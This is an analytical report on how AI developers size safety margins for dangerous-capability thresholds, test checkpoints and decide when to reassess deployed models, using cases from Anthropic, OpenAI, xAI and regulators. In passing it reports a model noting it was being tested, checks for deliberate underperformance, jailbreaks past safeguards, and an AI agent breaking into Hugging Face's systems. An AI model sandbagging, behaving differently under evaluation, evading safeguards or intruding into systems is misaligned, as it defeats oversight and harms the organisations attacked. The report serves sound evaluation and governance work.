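These factors look less extreme when converted to test scores. If the capability threshold is 60 points on the same test, a 6x buffer puts the alert at 52, a 20x buffer at 47 and an 80x buffer at 41. The full buffers put it at 38 and 32. The factors look more extreme when converted to time, because with progress of 9x a year, a 630x buffer puts the alert almost three years before the capability threshold. The company would then be acting on models that nobody would call close to that threshold.

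Anthropic's 6x buffer is small by comparison. A model just below the alert is at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so a 5x enhancement brings it to five sixths, which is still safe. But if training adds 4x before the next assessment and someone then applies the same enhancement, the model reaches more than three times the dangerous level.

In Anthropic's defence, it also promised to test every three months, so the buffer only had to cover enhancements that appeared between tests. If scaffolds improve steadily and add a factor of 5 over two years, they add about 1.2x in three months. Growth and enhancements together then come to 4.9x, which is within the 6x buffer. This argument fails when a gain comes all at once, as happened when a researcher tried Claude Code on CORE-Bench.

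Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor Google DeepMind's framework gives a number for the buffer, so outsiders can't compare the companies' buffers with this calculation. Either company may internally use a buffer larger or smaller than 6x.

### When multiplying counts a gain twice

Multiplying is right when both changes happen to the same model and neither reduces the effect of the other. This can be true of a model in training, which may gain 4x from more compute and another 5x from a scaffold. Multiplying is wrong for a released model whose weights no longer change, because the 4x growth from training applies to its successor, which will have its own assessment. For the released model, a company needs only the allowances for enhancements and measurement error, or 16x to 63x, as long as the enhancement figure covers the whole period until stronger safeguards are ready.

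A company also counts gains twice if it adds enhancements to a growth figure that already includes them. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so its 4x left out scaffolds. But a growth rate based on comparing finished products, each with the newest scaffold, already includes some of the gain from better scaffolds.

The allowance for enhancements should cover only those the testers didn't use. For example, a reasoning model already works step by step, so its score includes most of the gain the survey found for chain-of-thought prompting. A developer that has estimated its model's remaining headroom can use that estimate instead of the survey's figures, plus an allowance for methods not yet invented.

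Multiplying the worst case for every factor is also too pessimistic if the uncertainties are independent, because they are unlikely to all turn out badly at once. Suppose the company's best guess for enhancements is 10x, give or take a factor of 2, and measurement error is a factor of 3.2 either way. Engineers would combine the two uncertainties by squaring their logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root:

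√(0.30² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.58

This gives a combined factor of 10^0.58, or 3.8, instead of 2 × 3.2 = 6.4. The whole buffer becomes 4 × 10 × 2.5 × 3.8, or about 380x instead of 630x. The shortcut isn't safe if one mistake causes both errors. For instance, a badly chosen scaffold can lower the test score and leave more room for someone else to improve on it.

Multiplying sometimes gives too small a result, because an enhancement that adds little to the model under test may add much more to one with 4x the effective compute. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped only models above a certain size.

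### What the EU code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code, companies that sign it define tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting each one. When they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for what their assessments may have missed. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it depends partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose models have repeatedly turned out stronger than its tests suggested therefore needs a larger margin than one with a good record.

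To help with response time, Measure 1.1 also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to justify the estimate. Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within five months, and its safeguards take five months to build. Unless it starts building them now, it is accepting a 20% chance that they will be late. A regulator can check this calculation without rerunning any tests.

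Regulators could build a similar margin into thresholds based on training compute, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. If they multiplied each model's training compute by ten to allow for later enhancements, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as having used 2 × 10^25. This would in effect lower the threshold to 10^24.

A lower threshold would cause many more false alarms. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed even the existing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold to cover only the most advanced ones. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if it triggered only a quick test, and the full obligations applied only to models that did well on that test.

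### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic applied its 2025 standard eight days after the policy took effect. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls ASL-3, which protect against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and against theft of the weights. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold for such weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

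Anthropic had anticipated this situation in its policy, writing that there might be "a substantial period" when it couldn't show that its models were close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either. It also planned for models that needed safeguards the company hadn't finished building. In that case, it could block answers on certain subjects, pass those questions to a weaker model or make its monitoring more sensitive.

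Quick measures like these reduce the buffer a company needs. Suppose a company takes a month to test a model and two weeks to put temporary restrictions in place. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows only 1.3x in that time, compared with 2.5x over five months. The smaller buffer is enough only if the restrictions work, and Anthropic's policy required them to give the same level of assurance as the safeguards they replaced.

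By February 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model could automate a junior researcher's work. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, based partly on a survey of its own staff. Once a model scores near the maximum on a test, a company can't tell from the score how much of the buffer is left, and it needs either a harder test or the precaution Anthropic took with Opus 4.

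That precaution would have required less of Anthropic this time. Under the 2025 policy, a model at this threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how the company had limited the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. When acting early requires so little more, a company has less reason to rely on a close judgement that a model is still below the threshold.

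OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity 208 days before it placed one at Critical, the next threshold. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, which OpenAI said it treated as High as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it placed Astra at that level.

These dates mark decisions, not changes in capability. The real gap was probably no longer than the one between these dates, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not have fully reached the High level in February, and Astra had its capabilities before OpenAI classified it.

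A company that needs five months for testing and safeguards would have had 56 days to spare. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows only 3.5x in 208 days. A 6x buffer below Critical would therefore have triggered a warning in November 2025, before OpenAI had treated any model as High in this area. At 81x a year, the warning would have come in early April 2026. Either way, a company that waits until a model reaches one level before preparing for the next has little or no time to spare.

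OpenAI responded to the August warning by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. When it released the model in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. A company can pause work or restrict access within days, but it needs longer to build safeguards that would let most people use such a model. If the warning comes late, only these cruder measures are available.

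### How companies' policies deal with later enhancements

Few companies say how their assessments allow for enhancements that appear after testing. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks, because these contain the companies' formal commitments, and left out reports on individual models. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

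The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion asked how a company factors post-training enhancements into its assessments. Stelling and colleagues gave these scores:

| Company | Score for post-training enhancements |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 50% |
| OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, xAI | 0% |

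A company could earn credit by explaining how its tests include such enhancements or by stating how large a margin it leaves for later ones. It had to justify the margin with forecasts based on how fast earlier enhancements had improved, and account for the type of model, since users can often get more out of a reasoning model by paying for more computation. Anthropic earned its 50% for taking widely accessible enhancements into account, and Microsoft for promising to retest its models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

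Microsoft's score shows that the criterion also rewards frequent testing, which reduces the margin a company needs but doesn't determine how large it should be. Naver, by contrast, scored 90% for testing frequency, with an assessment every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, but 0% for enhancements.

The overall scores barely reflect companies' safety margins. Going by the published weights, the criterion on enhancements makes up less than 1% of the total, so a company could go from no margin to an excellent one and gain less than a percentage point. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they judged whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was well designed or kept. A company with a large margin that it never mentions would score zero for it. Anthropic's scores are for its 2025 policy, which it replaced two months later.

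### The cost of false alarms and late ones

A larger buffer means more false alarms and fewer late ones. Let *p* be the probability that a model will pass the threshold before the company has another chance to act, *F* the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the cost of adding them too late. Acting now is cheaper on average if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If acting late does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 5%. If it does 100 times as much harm, the company should act at about 1%. This is the best argument for Anthropic's 2025 standard. When the possible harm is a biological weapon, a company should act well before it thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold.

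*F* can be large, even though the formula makes false alarms look harmless. Filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate researchers. A pause in training delays useful products and may let a less careful competitor move ahead. With a 630x buffer, the company's precautions would cause these problems for years before preventing anything.

A company can delay restrictions on legitimate use by setting one alert to start preparing safeguards and a higher one to switch them on. In the calculation with a 5x enhancement, the alert at 38 points included 4 points for response time, so the company could start building safeguards at 38 and switch them on at 42. Testing every month would reduce the growth between assessments from 4x to 1.2x, and the company could then wait until 47. At 9x growth a year, waiting until 47 instead of 42 would allow a little over six more months of unrestricted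 legitimate use, but only if each monthly test is as accurate as a full assessment.

Some safeguards should still come early. The buffer should be larger for security than for restrictions on users, because a company can remove a filter that proves unnecessary but can't get stolen weights back. Security also inconveniences customers less.

Frequent alarms also tempt companies to move the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI published no explanation that would let outsiders judge whether Grok 4 was the reason. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test turned out to be too cautious, the company had to write a new one and update its public policy before it resumed training.

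## Testing a training checkpoint instead of the released model

A company measures its safety buffer from a test score, but the score often comes from an earlier version of the model than the one it releases. This is hard to avoid because training may continue almost until the release date, which would leave little time to test the final version. A biology trial, for example, needs experts to spend days on a task and graders to read their reports afterwards.

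That gap has been shrinking. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but days with o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that AISI had three working days with an early checkpoint. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, got one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. Apollo found that the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because designing experiments to get round this would have taken too long.

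A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Both claims can be true, depending on what the company changes in the model after the checkpoint.

### What can change before release

| Change after the checkpoint | Error in the early result |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Usually too low, though a model can lose some skills while gaining others |
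| Refusal training | Too high for ordinary users, about right for someone who gets round the refusals |
| Longer context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) | Too low on long tasks |
| New tools or a better scaffold | Too low |
| Larger inference budget | Too low |
| Smaller inference budget | Too high |

Refusal training is the hardest of these to interpret. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it, but someone may find a way past the refusal. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers testing GPT-5.5 took six hours to find a method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Both the model and its safeguards can therefore differ between test and release.

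To measure capability separately from refusal, companies test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests or has had that training removed. In July 2026 Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert political influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short. The fully trained version refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model was unable to do them or only unwilling.

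A different inference budget can change a model's performance even when the weights stay the same. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55% at its low effort setting and 65% at its maximum. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a larger inference budget. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises the system card, OpenAI tests Pro separately only when it thinks the larger budget could materially affect a risk. Hacking is a clear candidate for a separate test because hacking scores have kept rising with the token budget.

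### What companies test

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several partly trained checkpoints with ordinary safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints and the final release candidate. Some versions did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on multiple versions and reported the highest score any of them achieved on each test.

Using the highest score from any tested version is cautious, because the final version isn't always the strongest in every area. It also inflates scores. If chance independently shifts each score by about 5 points, the highest score among five equally capable versions will be about 6 points too high on average. Overstating capability is the safer error, but it distorts comparisons between models if the company tested more versions of one than of the other.

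A low score can also mean that a model held back. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked for this. The company took 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals and deliberate mistakes.

Trials with human participants were too slow to repeat on every version. Anthropic ran them on one early helpful-only checkpoint, then compared its automated scores with those of the released model and concluded that the two had similar dangerous capabilities. However, Anthropic also described its automated tests for the higher biological threshold as largely saturated, so the two versions could get similar scores even if their capabilities differed. The comparison is more convincing on tests where scores were well below the maximum, such as a virology test on which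 the model scored 48%.

According to *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of OpenAI's o1 system card, OpenAI also ran its dangerous capability tests on a nearly final checkpoint of o1, and ran several other safety tests on the release version. The release version was better at following instructions and formatting its answers. OpenAI judged these changes small enough for the earlier results to still apply. But formatting can matter a great deal to an agent. In the hacking experiments by Turtayev and colleagues, a feature that made GPT-4o format its commands correctly let it solve 8 more of the 85 tasks.

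By 2026 OpenAI was also treating checkpoints themselves as a risk. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes encrypting them and requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use the model internally. An assessment timed only for the public release would come too late for that internal use. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 stated the latest version its safety finding covered, so readers could tell when the finding no longer applied.

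### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step network attack. The checkpoint tested in April 2026 completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the one tested in May completed it in 6 of 10. AISI said that capability can jump without a new model release.

Doubling the number of successes looks like a large improvement, but ten runs of each version are too few to establish one. Suppose the two versions were equally good. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and the chance that exactly *k* of those nine would fall to the first version is

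C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Fisher's exact test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 3 and 6. The total is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Equally good versions would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

This doesn't show that the versions were equally good. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates extends from the newer version being 12 percentage points worse to it being 60 points better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten runs of each version would give a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard, only about 12% of the time. AISI would need about 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 375 of each for the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%.

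Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had completed it. Across the two simulations, at ten runs each, the older version succeeded in 3 of 20 runs and the newer in 9 of 20, a difference with a p-value of about 0.08.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on more tests, combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the newer version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead. The two checkpoints were therefore roughly four months of progress apart, though with wide uncertainty. The index includes AISI's simulated attacks, so it isn't fully independent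 of the results above.

Anthropic gave its partner companies the newer version on 7 April, when it announced the model. Some of the first public results therefore came from a weaker version than the one already in use. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why some people, citing scores from the early checkpoint, argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

If a second checkpoint does twice as well on a dangerous task, a company setting a margin should make the cautious assumption that it is stronger, without waiting for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Further runs can show whether that assumption was wrong. AISI could also get more information from the same runs by comparing the number of steps completed.

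### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

An early version can also score higher than the released one. In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the visual puzzles described above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% within the benchmark's ordinary spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

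ARC Prize listed five differences between the versions:

- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could process images, while the preview handled only text.
- It had less computation available for each answer.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products.
- The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the released model had no direct training on it. (ARC Prize scored both on separate, semi-private puzzles.)

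The published scores don't show how much each difference contributed. Comparing the models at the same effort setting doesn't resolve this, because the released model used less computation at "low" than the preview did. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers for easier puzzles. A safety team that drops runs that time out has the same problem, because its score is then based disproportionately on easier tasks.

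The gap on FrontierMath was similar. In December OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 had scored over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI's own test of the released model gave a score of about 10%, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) says was published on 18 April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems (the older set had 180, the newer 290), according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. Candid.Technology reports that an OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness.

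The December scores overstated what most customers could get from the model in April 2025. They were still useful for safety because they showed what OpenAI's own staff could get from such a model with far more computation, and perhaps what someone who stole the weights and had a large budget could get. A company might reasonably use the higher score to decide how well to protect the weights and the lower one to decide which requests to block. It would need to know that the scores came from different versions of the model, run with different amounts of computation.

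### Carrying a result over

A full assessment of a checkpoint can still count for the released model if the company shows that the two are close enough. A short set of shared tests, run on both versions, is a practical way to do this:

1. Record the version, scaffold, tools, context length and inference budget behind each result from the full assessment.
2. Choose the shared tests before the final version exists. Leave out tasks that every version passes, and include the steps at which the checkpoint failed, since one new skill there could complete an attack.
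3. Set in advance the largest gain that the company will accept without a full retest.
4. Run both versions on the same tasks with the checkpoint's settings. Then run the final version again with the settings that customers will have.
5. Retest fully if the gain could plausibly exceed the limit, even if the measured gain is below it.
6. Publish the shared results and state which version each part of the assessment used.

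Running the final version twice, once with the checkpoint's tools and budget and once with the new ones, separates the effect of further training from that of new tools or a larger budget. Testing the o3 preview and the released o3 at equal budgets would have shown how much of the drop in score came from the model itself.

The safety margin should determine the limit on changes between the tested checkpoint and the released model. Suppose a checkpoint scored 15 points below the capability threshold, and the company needs 10 of those points for measurement error, headroom and growth after release. It can then allow at most 5 points for changes between the checkpoint and the release.

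The company now runs 200 shared tasks on both versions. The checkpoint solves 100 and the final version solves 108, a gain of 4 points. Behind these totals, the final version solved 20 tasks that the checkpoint failed, and failed 12 that the checkpoint solved. The standard error of the gain, in percentage points, is

100 × √(20 + 12 − 8²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.8

The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 4 + 1.645 × 2.8, or about 8.6 points. Although the measured gain was only 4, this is above the limit of 5, so the company has to retest. With different tasks for each version, the upper end would have been about 12 points, because luck in the choice of tasks would have added to the uncertainty. Using four times as many shared tasks would lower the upper end from 8.6 to 6.3, which is still too high. If the company has no time to retest, it can delay the release or add the stronger safeguards as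 a precaution.

The calculation assumes that a one-point difference on the shared tests corresponds to a one-point difference on the full assessment. This is doubtful when the full assessment is a trial with people. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on an automated test of creative biology, up from 52% for Opus 4.5. Yet in a trial where experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus, those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference. Even so, a company that carries over the result of a human trial based on automated scores should first check, on several older models, that the two kinds of result rise together.

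The prompts can also bias the comparison. Testers may have spent weeks adapting their prompts and scaffold to the checkpoint, and the final version may work best with different ones. A few days of elicitation on the final version reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of poorly suited prompts or scaffolding for a lack of progress.

Naming the version behind each score matters most when a company reports the highest score from several versions, as Anthropic did for biology. It would let outsiders see whether the final model or an earlier one scored highest.

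### Using checkpoints as an early warning

Testing several checkpoints from one training run shows how fast capability is rising, which a single test of the final model can't. Anthropic considered trends during training when it decided which safeguards Opus 4.6 needed.

Suppose a company plans eight weeks of reinforcement learning and has an alert threshold score of 45. Checkpoints from weeks two, four and six score 30, 36 and 42. If scores keep rising at this rate, the final model will score 48. The company could have made the same forecast after the second checkpoint, four weeks before the end of training, and started work on the safeguards then.

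Measurement error makes the forecast uncertain. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the 95% range for the final model's true score is about 33 to 63. Using nine times as many tasks would narrow that range to about 43 to 53. The company also has to test comparable versions of the model each time. If the first three checkpoints are helpful-only and the last has learned to refuse, the scores may level off even though the model is still becoming more capable.

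Even so, a rough forecast in week four would be reason enough to book outside experts for the final assessment.

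## Deciding when a deployed or updated model must be assessed again

What people can do with a model keeps changing after its release, as the developer updates it and users discover new ways to use it. A re-evaluation trigger is an event or measurement that requires the developer to assess the model again, and there are five kinds.

| Trigger | What would detect it | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
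| New weights, for example after fine-tuning | A version log, and the same tests on the old and new versions | The developer |
| New tools or wider access | A check of every product launch | The developer's product team, or a customer who builds the tool |
| A larger inference budget | Usage limits, bills and tests at the new budget | The developer for its own limits, heavy users for repeated attempts |
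| A discovery by outsiders | Leaderboards, papers, bug reports and incidents | The outsider |
| The passage of time | A calendar | Everyone |

A developer can test its own changes before release, provided its safety team hears about them. Staff who let paying customers run the model for longer may not know that scores on hacking tests rise with the token budget, so they may not think to tell the safety team. The company can prevent this by requiring the safety team's approval for every launch.

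Outsiders may discover a problem with a model before its developer does. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced that its own models had been behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Companies that sign the European Commission's code choose their own trigger points for light tests, but must justify them. If the results are worrying, the company tests more thoroughly or repeats the full process of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they aren't.

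The company also gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risk acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, a company could write that its conclusion fails if anyone gets the model to score above 50 on a certain hacking test. This would give the company a precise trigger for updating the report, set before anyone knew which model update would meet it.

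The code gives four other examples of grounds for an update:

- The model's capabilities change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

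The last of these can apply to a model that hasn't changed. If an outsider's scaffold doubled a released model's score on a dangerous capability test, the company would have to revisit its conclusion.

If the company changed the model on purpose, it must finish the full process and the updated report before customers get the new version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the code doesn't define in days. A company's most capable models also need an updated report every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

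A company can skip the outside testers and the six-monthly updates for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different way of causing harm. It must also score no higher than the older model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. If the older model later no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

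This saves effort on models such as a cheaper, weaker version of an existing product. But the older model doesn't need to have gone through the code's full process if it was on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the code. A company can therefore compare a new model with one that nobody assessed to the same standard, as long as the company has no reason to think the older model's risk is unacceptable.

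Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an update led to a new assessment. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the code for requiring companies to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more public but requires less. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with this law, gives no test for this. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a document separate from its scaling policy.

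New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so developers will probably face the same undefined phrase there. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Rules the companies wrote

Anthropic publishes off-cycle analyses between its regular Risk Reports. These cover models that only its own staff use, as well as significantly more capable public releases. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The relevant risks are that the model sabotages important work or automates research.

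The 30 days run from Anthropic's decision about the model, not from the day staff start using it. If the company decides three weeks after internal use begins, the public may not learn of the risk until day 51. By then, effective compute would have grown 1.4x at 9x a year, or 1.8x at 81x a year. The rule only sets a deadline for publishing, and the company can use the model in the meantime. The next Risk Report must review whether the decision to use it was reasonable.

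OpenAI's governance framework, from May 2026, describes how the company follows the European code, but its wording is looser in several places:

| Subject | European code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests at trigger points | Companies "will" run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Most capable models | An updated report every six months | A decision every six months on whether to update |
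| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, behaviour and tools "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |

Signing the code still commits OpenAI to the stricter wording, but the differences matter if staff follow the company's own framework instead. If a model had become slightly more capable since its last report, the code would require an updated report, while OpenAI's framework would let staff decide that the gain was immaterial.

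OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is also due to change. The company announced the rewrite in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged its new model by the existing framework, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. That division would suit a rule requiring a new assessment whenever a model moves from one stage to the next.

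### An agent and two products with missing reports

The launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 shows why a new product can matter as much as a new model. The agent could browse the web, run commands on a virtual computer and work through long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had used that level, and switched on the matching safeguards. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it couldn't rule that out.

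OpenAI had added those tools and trained a new model to use them at the same time. Running the older model, o3, with the same tools would have shown how much the tools added by themselves. The decision on safeguards didn't depend on this, since customers were getting both. But it matters for the next launch, when OpenAI may add a tool without any new training and have to guess whether that is enough to require an assessment.

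OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February, 17 business days later. OpenAI said it had tested the product before launch, so the delay doesn't prove that the assessment was late, but outsiders had no way to check that claim for three weeks. The European code now lets a company send its full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if it first supplies an interim version that explains why the risk is acceptable.

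In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. It solved about 55% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, the model it improved on. Whether that is a significant change depends on which model it is compared with. It was a large gain over GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already assessed stronger reasoning models such as o1, and GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be more dangerous than those. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter assessment, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published a page or two comparing the models on dangerous tasks.

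### Three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 an outside finding forced Anthropic to withdraw a model within days. Anthropic describes the events in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

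The US government learned of this and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests), which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, rather than a new capability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do something an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic was defending a product it had just lost for almost three weeks, but others can check this claim by running those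 models. Tech Brew's *A fabled return* reports the government's view that the jailbreak could threaten national security.

A developer should find out whether an outside discovery affects the safeguard results, the capability score or both before deciding what to retest. If someone has bypassed a safeguard, the developer needs to test the safeguards again. If someone has got the model to do something it failed at in the assessment, the capability score is too low, and a new classifier doesn't correct it.

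Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can others find it?

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's jailbreak would have scored low on the first question, and testers could have shown this by giving the tasks to older models. Such a scale would help most if a developer decided in advance what to do at each score, such as fully reassessing the model within two weeks if a score exceeds a certain level.

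### Testing a model in use again and again

A product can change without a change to its version name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models that customers are using. The models should refuse the prompts that ask for dangerous information and answer the harmless ones, some of which are close to the boundary.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. It still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. Between early October and early November, the share of dangerous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Most other models' results stayed steady, so a fault in the test is unlikely to explain the changes.

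These numbers measure refusals rather than capability, and Opus 5.5 gained no knowledge of biology that week. For both models, the change came from filters around the model, which block a request before or after the model processes it. A rule that requires reassessment only when a model has new weights would not have covered this change.

Anthropic mentioned the change on 9 November in the system card for two other models, saying it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. That mention would not have helped someone relying on an earlier test. By then, SecureBio had measured the size of the change and narrowed its date to a single week.

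Changing filters can also mislead people who test capability from outside. Suppose a tester asks harmless biology questions, the model is right on 80% of those it answers, and the tester counts blocked answers as wrong. If the filters block these questions as often as they blocked SecureBio's, the score would be 30% on 29 October and 45% on 5 November. The tester would report a gain of 15 points even though the model was no more capable than before. To avoid this, testers should count blocked answers separately from wrong ones.

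The fall in Grok's refusals matters even without a gain in capability. If a developer has argued that a model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, that argument weakens when the model begins to answer more of them. The developer can run its refusal tests on the live product every week and reassess the model when the refusal rate falls below the one its safety argument relied on.

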